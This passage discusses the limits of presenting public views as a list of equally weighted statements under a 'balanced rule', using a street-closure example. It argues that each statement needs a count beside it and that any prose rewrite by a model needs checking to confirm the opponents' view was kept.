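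Unlike a report, a list of statements leaves readers to work out how the statements differ, and under the balanced rule three of the five may express much the same position. The equal assignments also don't show how common each view is. If the opponents get the fifth statement about the street, the rule assigns 20 people to it, although only 15 oppose the closure. The list still needs a count beside each statement. A model could turn the list into readable prose, but someone would then have to check that the opponents' statement was still there.
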